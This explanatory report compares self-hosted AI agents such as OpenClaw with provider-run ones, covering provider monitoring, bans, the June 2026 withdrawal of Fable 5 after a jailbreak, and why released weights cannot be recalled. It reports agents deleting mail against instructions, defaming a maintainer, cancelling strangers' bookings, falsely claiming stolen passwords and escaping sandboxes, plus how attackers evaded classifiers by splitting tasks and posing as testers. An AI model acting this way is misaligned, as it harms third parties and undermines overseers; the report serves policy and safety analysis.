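# Self-hosted and provider-run AI agents: safety trade-offs of open release, and whether released capabilities can be recalled

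## What self-hosted and provider-run agents are, and who controls each part

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software around the model carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. Some agents run entirely on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Others run on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, using software, and sometimes a model, that anyone can download. Different people can control different parts of an agent, and part of the disagreement about which arrangement is safer comes from treating the whole agent as either open or closed.

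### Four layers, three deployments

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. A computer must load the weights to run the model, and whoever runs that computer can read the text going in and out and can switch the machine off. The agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its instructions, keeps its memory, passes its requests to tools and, in some configurations, asks a person for approval. The last part is the tools and passwords the agent uses, such as a mail account, browser, command line or card number.

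With a provider-run agent, the model and the agent software both run on the developer's or a vendor's servers. A self-hosted agent uses software that the user installs and runs. That software can call a provider's model over the internet, which is a mixed deployment, or use a model running on hardware the user controls, which is a fully local one.

| Layer | Provider-run | Mixed | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|
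| Weights | Provider | Provider | User, who has a copy |
| Computer running the model | Provider | Provider | User |
| Agent software | Provider | User | User |
| Tools and passwords | User grants access, provider's system uses it | User | User |

Real arrangements don't always fit these columns exactly. A user can run an agent on a rented server, whose owner can shut the server down but has no part in running the agent. In a mixed deployment, the provider need not be the model's developer, since any company with the hardware can host a model whose weights are public.

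### OpenClaw

The best-known self-hosted agent software is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's change history: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. Anthropic's lawyers had objected to the pun on the name of its model, Claude, and Steinberger never much liked "Moltbot". When he announced the final name, OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a week. It had passed 330,000 stars by the time *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the software.

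Users star a project to bookmark it, so these figures measure interest better than use. But *Agents Unleashed*, an account from the first weeks of the craze, reports millions of installations and a surge in demand for Mac Minis, which hobbyists bought to run an agent around the clock on a dedicated machine. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation took over the project. Version 2.0, released in August, had 933 contributors.

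The design centres on a gateway, a process that runs continuously, receives messages from chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and routes them. Wang and colleagues describe the parts around it: a runtime that splits a request into steps, a memory, a system of skills, and "execution nodes" that act on the host computer's files, terminal and browser. Skills are add-ons, often from third parties, that give the agent instructions or code for a new task. Some of the memory is plain text files. One of them, SOUL.md, holds the rules that govern the agent's behaviour, and according to *Agents Unleashed* both the user and the agent can edit it.

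The model is a replaceable part. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and many others, and its version 2.0 installer starts with whatever is already on the computer, whether that is a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key or a local model. The same installation can therefore change from a mixed deployment to a fully local one. OpenClaw's *Local models* includes a configuration that uses a hosted model first and a local one as fallback, switching between them turn by turn when the provider returns an error. If a provider cut off a user with that configuration, the agent would probably continue with the local model.

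### One task in three deployments

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a mailbox and pay the electricity bill it finds there.

With a provider-run agent, the request goes straight to the provider's servers, where the provider can log it or refuse it before it reaches the model. A self-hosted agent receives the request at the user's own gateway, usually through a chat app, whose operator relays the message. In a mixed deployment, the gateway adds its instructions and memory to the request and sends everything to the provider, which can again log or refuse it. In a fully local deployment, the gateway sends nothing to any AI company.

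Next the agent fetches the mail. The mail host sees the login and the requests in all three cases. The model has to read the messages to decide which are junk, so their text goes to wherever the model runs. This is easy to miss in a mixed deployment, where the memory files and passwords stay on the user's machine. Steinberger's announcement promised "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data.", but every email that the agent reads with Claude passes through a computer that the user does not control. OpenClaw's documentation calls local-only operation the strongest option for privacy.

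Then the model proposes an action, such as deleting 200 newsletters. In any deployment, the model may refuse, depending on its training. A provider can also run separate checks on the output and withhold it. The provider of a provider-run agent also controls execution. Its software deletes the messages, so it can pause the job halfway and has a record of what happened. In a mixed deployment, the provider sees the proposed command and later whatever result the user's software reports. It can stop responding, which stalls the agent at the next step, but it can't stop a command already running on the user's machine. In a fully local deployment, only the user or someone else with access to the machine can halt the work.

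That last power is less useful when the user is not at the machine. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, set OpenClaw to work on her inbox after telling it to confirm before acting. It began deleting mail in bulk. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her account of failing to stop it from her phone and running to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The screenshot that Willison reproduces shows her messages, from a question at 6:00 pm to "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, with deletion commands running in between. According to Yue, the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software compacted the conversation (condensed it to fit the model's limited working space), and her instruction was lost.

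To pay the bill, the agent also needs a password or a card, which involves another outside party. A provider can build its agent to ask for the user's click before any payment, while the user of a self-hosted agent has to set that up. However the agent is deployed, the bank sees and records the payment, and may block it or require a code. Mail hosts, banks and shops keep their own controls no matter who runs the agent, which somewhat limits what self-hosting can change.

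### Safety training, safety settings and filters

Yue's instruction was a sentence in a conversation, and it protected her only while the model could still read it. Sturdier protections sit elsewhere.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, so every copy of them includes it. To overcome it, someone has to alter the weights, usually by further training, or find a prompt that gets around it.

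A safety setting is a control in the agent software or on its host, such as an approval prompt, a sandbox (a walled-off environment for running commands), a password on the gateway, or a limit on network access. Turning one off requires no knowledge of machine learning. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how the software decides whether an agent may run a command on a real machine. The machine that would run the command enforces the policy. The modes range from blocking everything, through allowing listed commands and prompting for the rest, to running everything without ordinary prompts. The default on the user's own machine is to run commands without a list or prompts, while the default in a sandbox is to block them. The user can apply a preset named "cautious" or one named "yolo" with a single command. When prompts are on, it matters much less if the model forgets an instruction, because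 the program still holds the command back.

Other defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. But the scheme assumes what OpenClaw calls "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". The settings protect the operator from accidents and strangers, but since the operator can change all of them, they don't protect anyone from the operator.

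Provider-side filters belong to neither group. They are separate checks that run on a provider's servers, so a local model comes without them and the user has nothing to remove. OpenClaw's documentation warns users of this and advises them to match the agent's permissions to the model. In a mixed deployment, the filters therefore stay in place and the user cannot alter the model's safety training, but the user controls every safety setting. In a fully local deployment, the user can alter the training too.

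### Open weights and open-source software

OpenClaw is open source under the MIT licence, so anyone can read, change and redistribute its code. The model it uses may still be closed, as Claude is. A company can also put a freely downloadable model inside a product whose code it keeps secret.

Models also differ in how open they are. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. He reserves "open source" for those released with their training data and code too, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because much of their data is public, but not all. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for most of the models people download, and Lambert and Brand (2026) make the same point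 in *The ATOM Report* about the roughly 1,500 models they track.

Source code is easier for a user to check than model weights. A programmer who distrusts OpenClaw can find the line that controls whether a prompt appears and rewrite it. A user who has a model's weights can run, test and further train the model, but cannot tell what it will refuse by reading the weights. Without the training data, the user also cannot rebuild the model to see where a behaviour came from.

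Open weights also come with licences, some of which impose conditions or restrict how people may use the model. Lambert cites GLM-5.3, a large model that Zhipu released in August 2026, whose licence requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. He adds that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence is a contract, and people who ignore it can still run the model.

### What a local model needs

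The agent software will run on almost any computer. The model is more demanding because its weights have to fit in memory. Their size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one.

At the small end, OpenClaw's *Llama Cpp plugin reference* recommends Qwen3.5 4B for eligible machines with 8 GiB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. The model has about 4 billion parameters, compressed to a reduced precision of between five and six bits each, so the download is about 2.7 GB.

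GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters. In its standard format each takes one byte, so the weights take up roughly 743 GB. According to vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a setup guide for a widely used program that serves models, they fit on a single server with eight 141 GB graphics processors, or 1,128 GB in total. Part of the remaining memory holds the text being processed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need almost 1,500 GB, and the guide calls for several servers. A more heavily compressed copy still takes about 465 GB, some 170 times the size of the laptop model. GLM-5.3 uses only 39 billion parameters for any one piece of text, but this reduces computation, not memory, because the next piece may need different parameters.

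NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* describes an intermediate setup, which pairs a graphics card of 24 GB or more with a model of 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Local models* described a single 24 GB card as adequate only for lighter work. For comfortable use, it recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or about $30,000 of graphics hardware. The current version sets a much lower minimum, but warns that a model that can answer a short prompt may still fail at an agent's task, where the instructions, tool descriptions and history must all fit in the model's context window.

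Lambert and Brand find that models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads they track, although automated systems inflate the counts, especially for small models. So a fully local agent on a personal computer usually runs a far weaker model than the best open-weight ones. Most people who want GLM-5.3 in their agent will presumably pay a company to host it. Like the provider of a closed model, that company runs the computer, can read the traffic and can close the account, but the user can take the same weights to a different host.

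### Safer for whom, and than what

For the user, the dangers are lost mail, stolen passwords, unwanted payments and leaked private messages. Self-hosting can reduce the risk of leaked messages while making the other risks worse, so there may be no single safer choice even for one person.

Third parties affected by an agent did not choose to deploy it. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a gym's booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations. It successfully tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model behind a provider's controls, so the case is weak evidence for or against local models. It does show that an agent can benefit its user by disadvantaging someone else, and that the user may then have little reason to stop it.

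For society, the safety of a release depends on everything it lets people do, not only on how one agent behaves. This includes attacks by people who download the model. Safety also depends on whether anyone can intervene once misuse begins.

A user choosing an agent can compare a local model with a provider's agent that does the same job. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights compares releasing them with keeping them private. Even if the weights stay private, earlier open models, commercial services and ordinary hacking tools remain available. The danger that release adds to what already exists is its marginal risk. This can be small for a dangerous model, if equally dangerous ones are already in circulation, and large for a model that is safe in nearly everyone's hands.

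## How a provider monitors, restricts and shuts off an agent

The main safety argument for provider-run agents is that someone other than the user can see what the agent is doing and stop it. How well this works depends on the provider's controls, which apply to a request in sequence, some of them only days later. Anthropic has described its own controls and several of their failures in some detail, but it is an interested party, and other providers may do things differently.

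### From the login to the ban

A provider first checks who is making a request by requiring an account, or an access key tied to one, and usually a means of payment. This shows that someone is paying, but it is rather weak evidence of who they are. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals from two models, the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A provider can check more carefully for particular models. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. The general public gets Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

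Providers also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange as it happens and look for harmful requests or answers. When a cybersecurity classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Fable 5 launched with a fallback that switched users silently, which Anthropic had disclosed only in the technical document accompanying the release. Two days later the company made the switch visible and said "We made the wrong tradeoff". A silent switch is a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that loses its better model halfway through a long job may do the rest of the job worse.

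If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still decline it because of its safety training. The provider also keeps logs and reviews them later for patterns, which can reveal misuse that a check on single requests would miss. For example, one request to scan a network looks ordinary, but several hundred aimed at different companies probably don't. By the time a review finds the misuse, however, the model has already answered.

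Reviewers' findings can lead to a ban. Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had identified them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), highlights that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. These figures cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught, so they don't show how much it missed.

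Finally, a provider can withdraw a model from everyone.

In a mixed deployment all of these controls still exist but have gaps. In a fully local one only the model's refusals remain.

| Control | Mixed deployment | Fully local deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Covers the account or key, not whoever is instructing the agent | None |
| Classifiers | Run on whatever reaches the provider | None, unless the user installs some |
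| Model's refusals | Stay in place | Present in the original weights, but removable |
| Logs and review | Cover the model's traffic, not the user's machine | Only what the user's own software records |
| Account ban | Ends access to that provider's models | No account to ban |
| Withdrawal | Ends access to that model | No effect on existing copies |

The middle column somewhat overstates a provider's oversight, because it assumes that the user sends everything to one provider. If the agent switches between models, each provider may see only a fragment of the work. When a company hosts someone else's open-weight model, it chooses which filters, if any, to run.

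### How Anthropic sorts cyber requests

Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use.

Prohibited use covers requests that help attackers far more than defenders. It includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware, phishing to deliver it, and moving stolen data off a victim's machines. The classifiers are supposed to block all of it, though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software.

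High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional security testers: breaking into systems with permission, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and extending access once inside. According to Anthropic, whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads text can't establish either. Fable 5 therefore blocks such work for everybody, including legitimate testers, until the company has "better controls to limit access to known good actors".

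Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The classifiers aren't meant to block benign use, which includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches and taking malware apart to study it.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. It also makes a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model or its filters into dropping a restriction) less useful, because one that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users.

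A provider's restrictions can depend partly on what other companies release. Anthropic, for example, treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. When a competitor releases a model that can easily find it, with or without publishing the weights, the same request becomes low-risk and Anthropic has less reason to refuse it.

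Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also measures marginal risk, but for the failure of a filter instead of a release of weights. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

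### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the order unprecedented.

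The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, reported that the standoff lasted 18 days and credited the one added filter with ending it.

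The recall worked about as well as a recall can. As far as is known, nobody outside Anthropic had the weights, so no one else could keep running the model. OpenClaw users who had chosen Fable 5 lost it along with everyone else, although their agents could carry on with another model. When Fable 5 returned, every user got the corrected version without installing anything. Anthropic could take back everything except what people had already produced with the model in its three days on the market.

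It is less clear how much danger the recall removed. Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the capabilities the Amazon researchers had demonstrated remained available throughout the standoff, including from Kimi, an open-weight model whose existing copies no order could have disabled. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. A government might also reasonably worry that people who had got a short way past the filters would soon get further, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But by 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one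 that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The restrictions affected people who had done nothing wrong. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American customers also lost the models without warning. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, while customers using Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of users. Such checks would narrow the effect of the next order, but users would have to hand over more personal information.

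Some users had objected to Anthropic's control of the model even before the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported complaints about limits on the help that Fable 5 gave AI researchers, including one critic's view that "concentrating these capabilities fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". Anyone who can compel the provider can also have the model shut off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration, which gives little assurance to a business that has built its agents on one hosted model.

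### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Four months earlier, a self-hosted agent had done harm that proved much harder to stop. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. In February 2026 Shambaugh closed a code submission from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an OpenClaw agent. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an article on his blog, The Shamblog, the agent then researched his past contributions and personal information. It published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact.

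About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

A few days later, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, the operator calls the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". After the attack, the operator told the agent "you should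 act more professional" and kept it running for six more days.

Nobody has established which model wrote the post, and the AI Incident Database lists it as an unknown large language model (*Incident 1373*). The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down, but contained none of the usual tricks for getting around safety training. Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked through their websites. A reader replied under his post that someone could get a hit piece without asking for one, by requesting an emotional response to discrimination. That objection seems right, and the agent's post did use the language of discrimination. The objection also suggests that a provider's filters might well have let the request through.

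It is also uncertain how far the agent acted alone. In a third post, also kept by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh reports finding that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. He put the odds at 75% that it wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Willison (2026), in a note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might do something like this unprompted, but noted that it would be trivial to tell one to do it.

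The operator could have stopped the agent at any moment by turning off the virtual machine. Shambaugh could close the agent's code submission, and had done so. GitHub hosted the agent's account and blog, and could have removed both. Each provider of a hosted model could have refused a request or banned the account if it had noticed anything in its share of the traffic, but the operator could then have switched to another provider. The OpenClaw project could do nothing, because its software was already on the operator's machine. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He had asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record.

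Shambaugh concluded that there is "no central actor in control of these agents". He pointed out that OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open models and run on free software that hundreds of thousands of personal computers already have. He is right that only the operator could have switched the whole agent off, and nobody could find the operator. But he may understate what the sites an agent visits can do. When another agent wrote articles for Wikipedia, the site's volunteer editors banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The ban protected Wikipedia but didn't stop the agent, which then published blog posts complaining about the editors.

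*Tech Things*, on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, draws a more drastic conclusion from the case. It argues that locally run software offers no obvious point of leverage, which leaves the large model providers. Governments could require them to verify their customers and report misuse, or even forbid them to serve arbitrary outside software. Such rules would cover agents that run locally but use a provider's model, possibly including this one. They would not affect agents whose models also run locally, and might encourage people who want to avoid scrutiny to use those instead.

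The June withdrawal is an imperfect comparison because Anthropic took a model away from everyone, while ending Rathbun's activity required stopping one user. A provider would do that by finding and banning the user's account, and Anthropic's record of doing so is less impressive.

### How late detection came, and what it achieved

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets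 and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Claude Code normally runs on the user's computer and calls a model on Anthropic's servers, and the attackers had wrapped it in their own framework, so control was closer to that of a mixed deployment than that of a purely provider-run agent.

The attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their framework also split the attack into small tasks, such as checking a password or scanning a server, that each looked legitimate on its own. Both methods exploited weaknesses already visible in the cyber categories. A provider can't easily verify authorisation, and checking a single request doesn't reveal the purpose of the whole operation. The operation's sustained activity exposed it, reaching thousands of requests at its peak, several per second.

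By that time the attackers had already broken into some of their targets. Anthropic took ten more days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It did not say when the attack began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed.

Detecting the attack still allowed Anthropic to close the accounts, notify affected organisations, pass intelligence to the authorities and improve its classifiers. If the attackers had run a model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no logs from which to notice the attack or warn the victims. But banning an attacker's account does not remove the attacker from a network they have already entered. Claude had created a back-door account in at least one system, and there was evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. The attackers also kept their hacking tools, which were mostly ordinary open-source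 ones. They lost the model, at least until they could find another, but it had not been entirely reliable. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Similar operations have got through since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic described these as its most notable cases and not typical misuse, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, so they can't be used to estimate how often such operations occur. They do show that attackers still find a closely monitored service worth using.

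Resold and stolen accounts also weaken the controls. If someone opens an account, passes the provider's checks and sells the login, the provider's records identify the seller. A ban costs the buyer only the price of another account. Theft is a particular problem for mixed deployments, because the access key sits on the user's machine and anyone who copies it can send requests in the owner's name. The provider may then bill and ban the owner. Classifiers and log review work better in these cases because they assess what an account does, regardless of who is using it, so providers have reason to invest in them even where identity checks improve.

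Keeping the whole agent on a company's own systems doesn't guarantee control. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents of agents evading their sandboxes by September 2026, and AI developers and evaluators were running some of those agents.

Developers can also copy a hosted model's capabilities by training their own weaker models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In a September report, Anthropic accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish open-weight models, so if the accusation is correct, some of Claude's capabilities may already be in files that anyone can download. Banning the accounts that collected the outputs would not recall those capabilities.

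## Why released weights and code cannot be called back

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it turned off a model on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because the model now runs on other people's computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open-weight releases are irreversible. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 assessment by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, makes the same point about "all digital data in the Internet age". A release as a whole can't be reversed, but a recall involves several tasks, and developers can do some of them in part.

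### Four tasks in a recall

To undo a release completely, a developer would have to stop new downloads, disable or at least correct the copies people already have, and find out who holds them. How much of this is possible depends on what the developer released.

| Task | Hosted service | Agent software | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| End new downloads | Yes, by closing access | Only from the official source | Only from the official source |
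| Disable existing copies | Yes | Only if the program needs a server's permission to run | No |
| Correct existing copies | Yes, for everyone at once | Only where users install the update | No, but the developer can publish a new version beside the old one |
| Find who holds copies | Account records show who had access | Partly | Partly, for the first download |

The provider of a hosted service can do all four because every copy is on its own machines. This is harder with agent software. A vendor can build in a remote off switch by making the program contact a server before it starts, but if the program is open source, any competent programmer can delete that check.

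Weights are even harder to recall than code because they are only numbers, with no program that could check for an update or prevent them from loading. A developer can release a corrected model, but anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file, and those may be the people the developer most wants to stop.

Finding the people who have copies is also difficult. A hosting site can count downloads and may know which accounts made them, but it can't track the files afterwards. NTIA notes that modified models are difficult to monitor unless someone uploads them publicly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models "circulating in the wild" among those researchers still need to develop.

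### From first upload to application

Suppose a developer uploads the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. If the developer deleted the files before anyone downloaded them, the recall would be complete.

Released weights can be copied within hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, so the deletion did little more than end downloads from Microsoft's own page.

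Once a user has downloaded the example model, they can run it without a connection to Hugging Face or the developer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 GB, which is too much for many laptops, so someone compresses them (quantization) to four and a half bits per parameter, which shrinks the file to about 4.5 GB. The compressed version is a different file, so a search for exact duplicates of the original will not find it.

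The person who compressed the model then republishes it under another account, often in several sizes and formats. Before compression, someone else may have removed the model's safety training or merged it with another model. If the developer deletes the original upload, these versions stay online.

Next, someone uploads a compressed version to a registry, a catalogue from which a program on the user's computer can download and start a model with one command. If a different company runs the registry, removing the model from Hugging Face does not remove it there. Finally, programmers build applications that request the model by name. If the registry deletes the model, new installations fail until someone points the application to another copy, but existing installations keep working because the weights are already on the disk.

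The best-known early case involved LLaMA, which Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. The weights soon leaked publicly. In March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository that helped people download them, and GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. In June, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) still referred to the model's "unrestrained availability" in a letter to Meta.

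### How much copying there is

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), has the most detailed count of this copying. It covers only models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed, which are probably the copies a developer would most like to recall.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for models with their safety training removed. They used 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through every repository from 15 accounts known for producing such models. This gave them 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified each one as an original model of this kind, a compressed copy of one, a merge of several models, a malicious dataset or a false match. About 30% were false matches. The remaining 12,360 repositories included 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

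That is an average of about 2.4 compressed copies per original, but the number varies widely. One producer's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's had fewer than two each on average. Some models presumably have none. Deleting one repository might remove such a model from public view, but a developer is probably not worried about a model that nobody copied.

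One group of people removes safety training from models, and a mostly different group republishes the results. At least 1,055 accounts produced models with the safety training removed, and 61% of them produced only one. At least 1,011 accounts republished these models, but three of them made 52% of all the compressed copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. Another converts many models of all kinds, and those without safety training make up only 6% of its output. 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between producers and republishers, so a producer can disappear without affecting the rest of the supply.

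Production of models with their safety training removed rose sharply once people could automate the removal. Before November 2025, the work required some knowledge of a model's internal structure, and producers published about 89 originals a month. A free tool then reduced the work to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the average was about 338 a month. The tool does not seem to explain the whole increase. In its first month, people used it for 132 originals, 55.5% of the total, so other methods must have accounted for about 106, which is also above the earlier average.

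10a Labs then searched GitHub for software built on these models and found 1,643 applications that used one, recommended one or selected one by default. It judged 411 of them (25%) to be explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the missing safety training. It classified the rest as ambiguous because their functions could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that most are small projects with few users.

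These numbers are uncertain. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models the search missed or how many the classifier mislabelled. The 25% figure is especially uncertain because it depends on judging what a programmer intended. The study also counted repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights. But it left out private copies, direct downloads and the main Chinese hosting sites, so there may well be many more copies than it found.

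10a Labs concludes that taking down a producer's repository does not meaningfully reduce a model's availability. That seems likely for popular models, but 10a Labs bases the conclusion on the number of copies and did not test what happens after a takedown. A partial test may have occurred after the researchers collected their data, when one of the three largest republishing accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says those models persist as copies elsewhere but did not count how many.

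### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic's attempt to recall agent software in March 2026 shows what takedowns can do when a developer has money, lawyers and a cooperative hosting site. On 31 March the company published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and mistakenly included a file of about 60 MB that led to the program's full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, and that people had copied the code across GitHub within hours.

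The leak exposed the agent software, which supplies some of the guardrails. It did not include the weights of any Claude model, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Anyone who ran the leaked program with Claude still depended on Anthropic's servers. One security researcher worried that the code might help sophisticated attackers work around existing safeguards.

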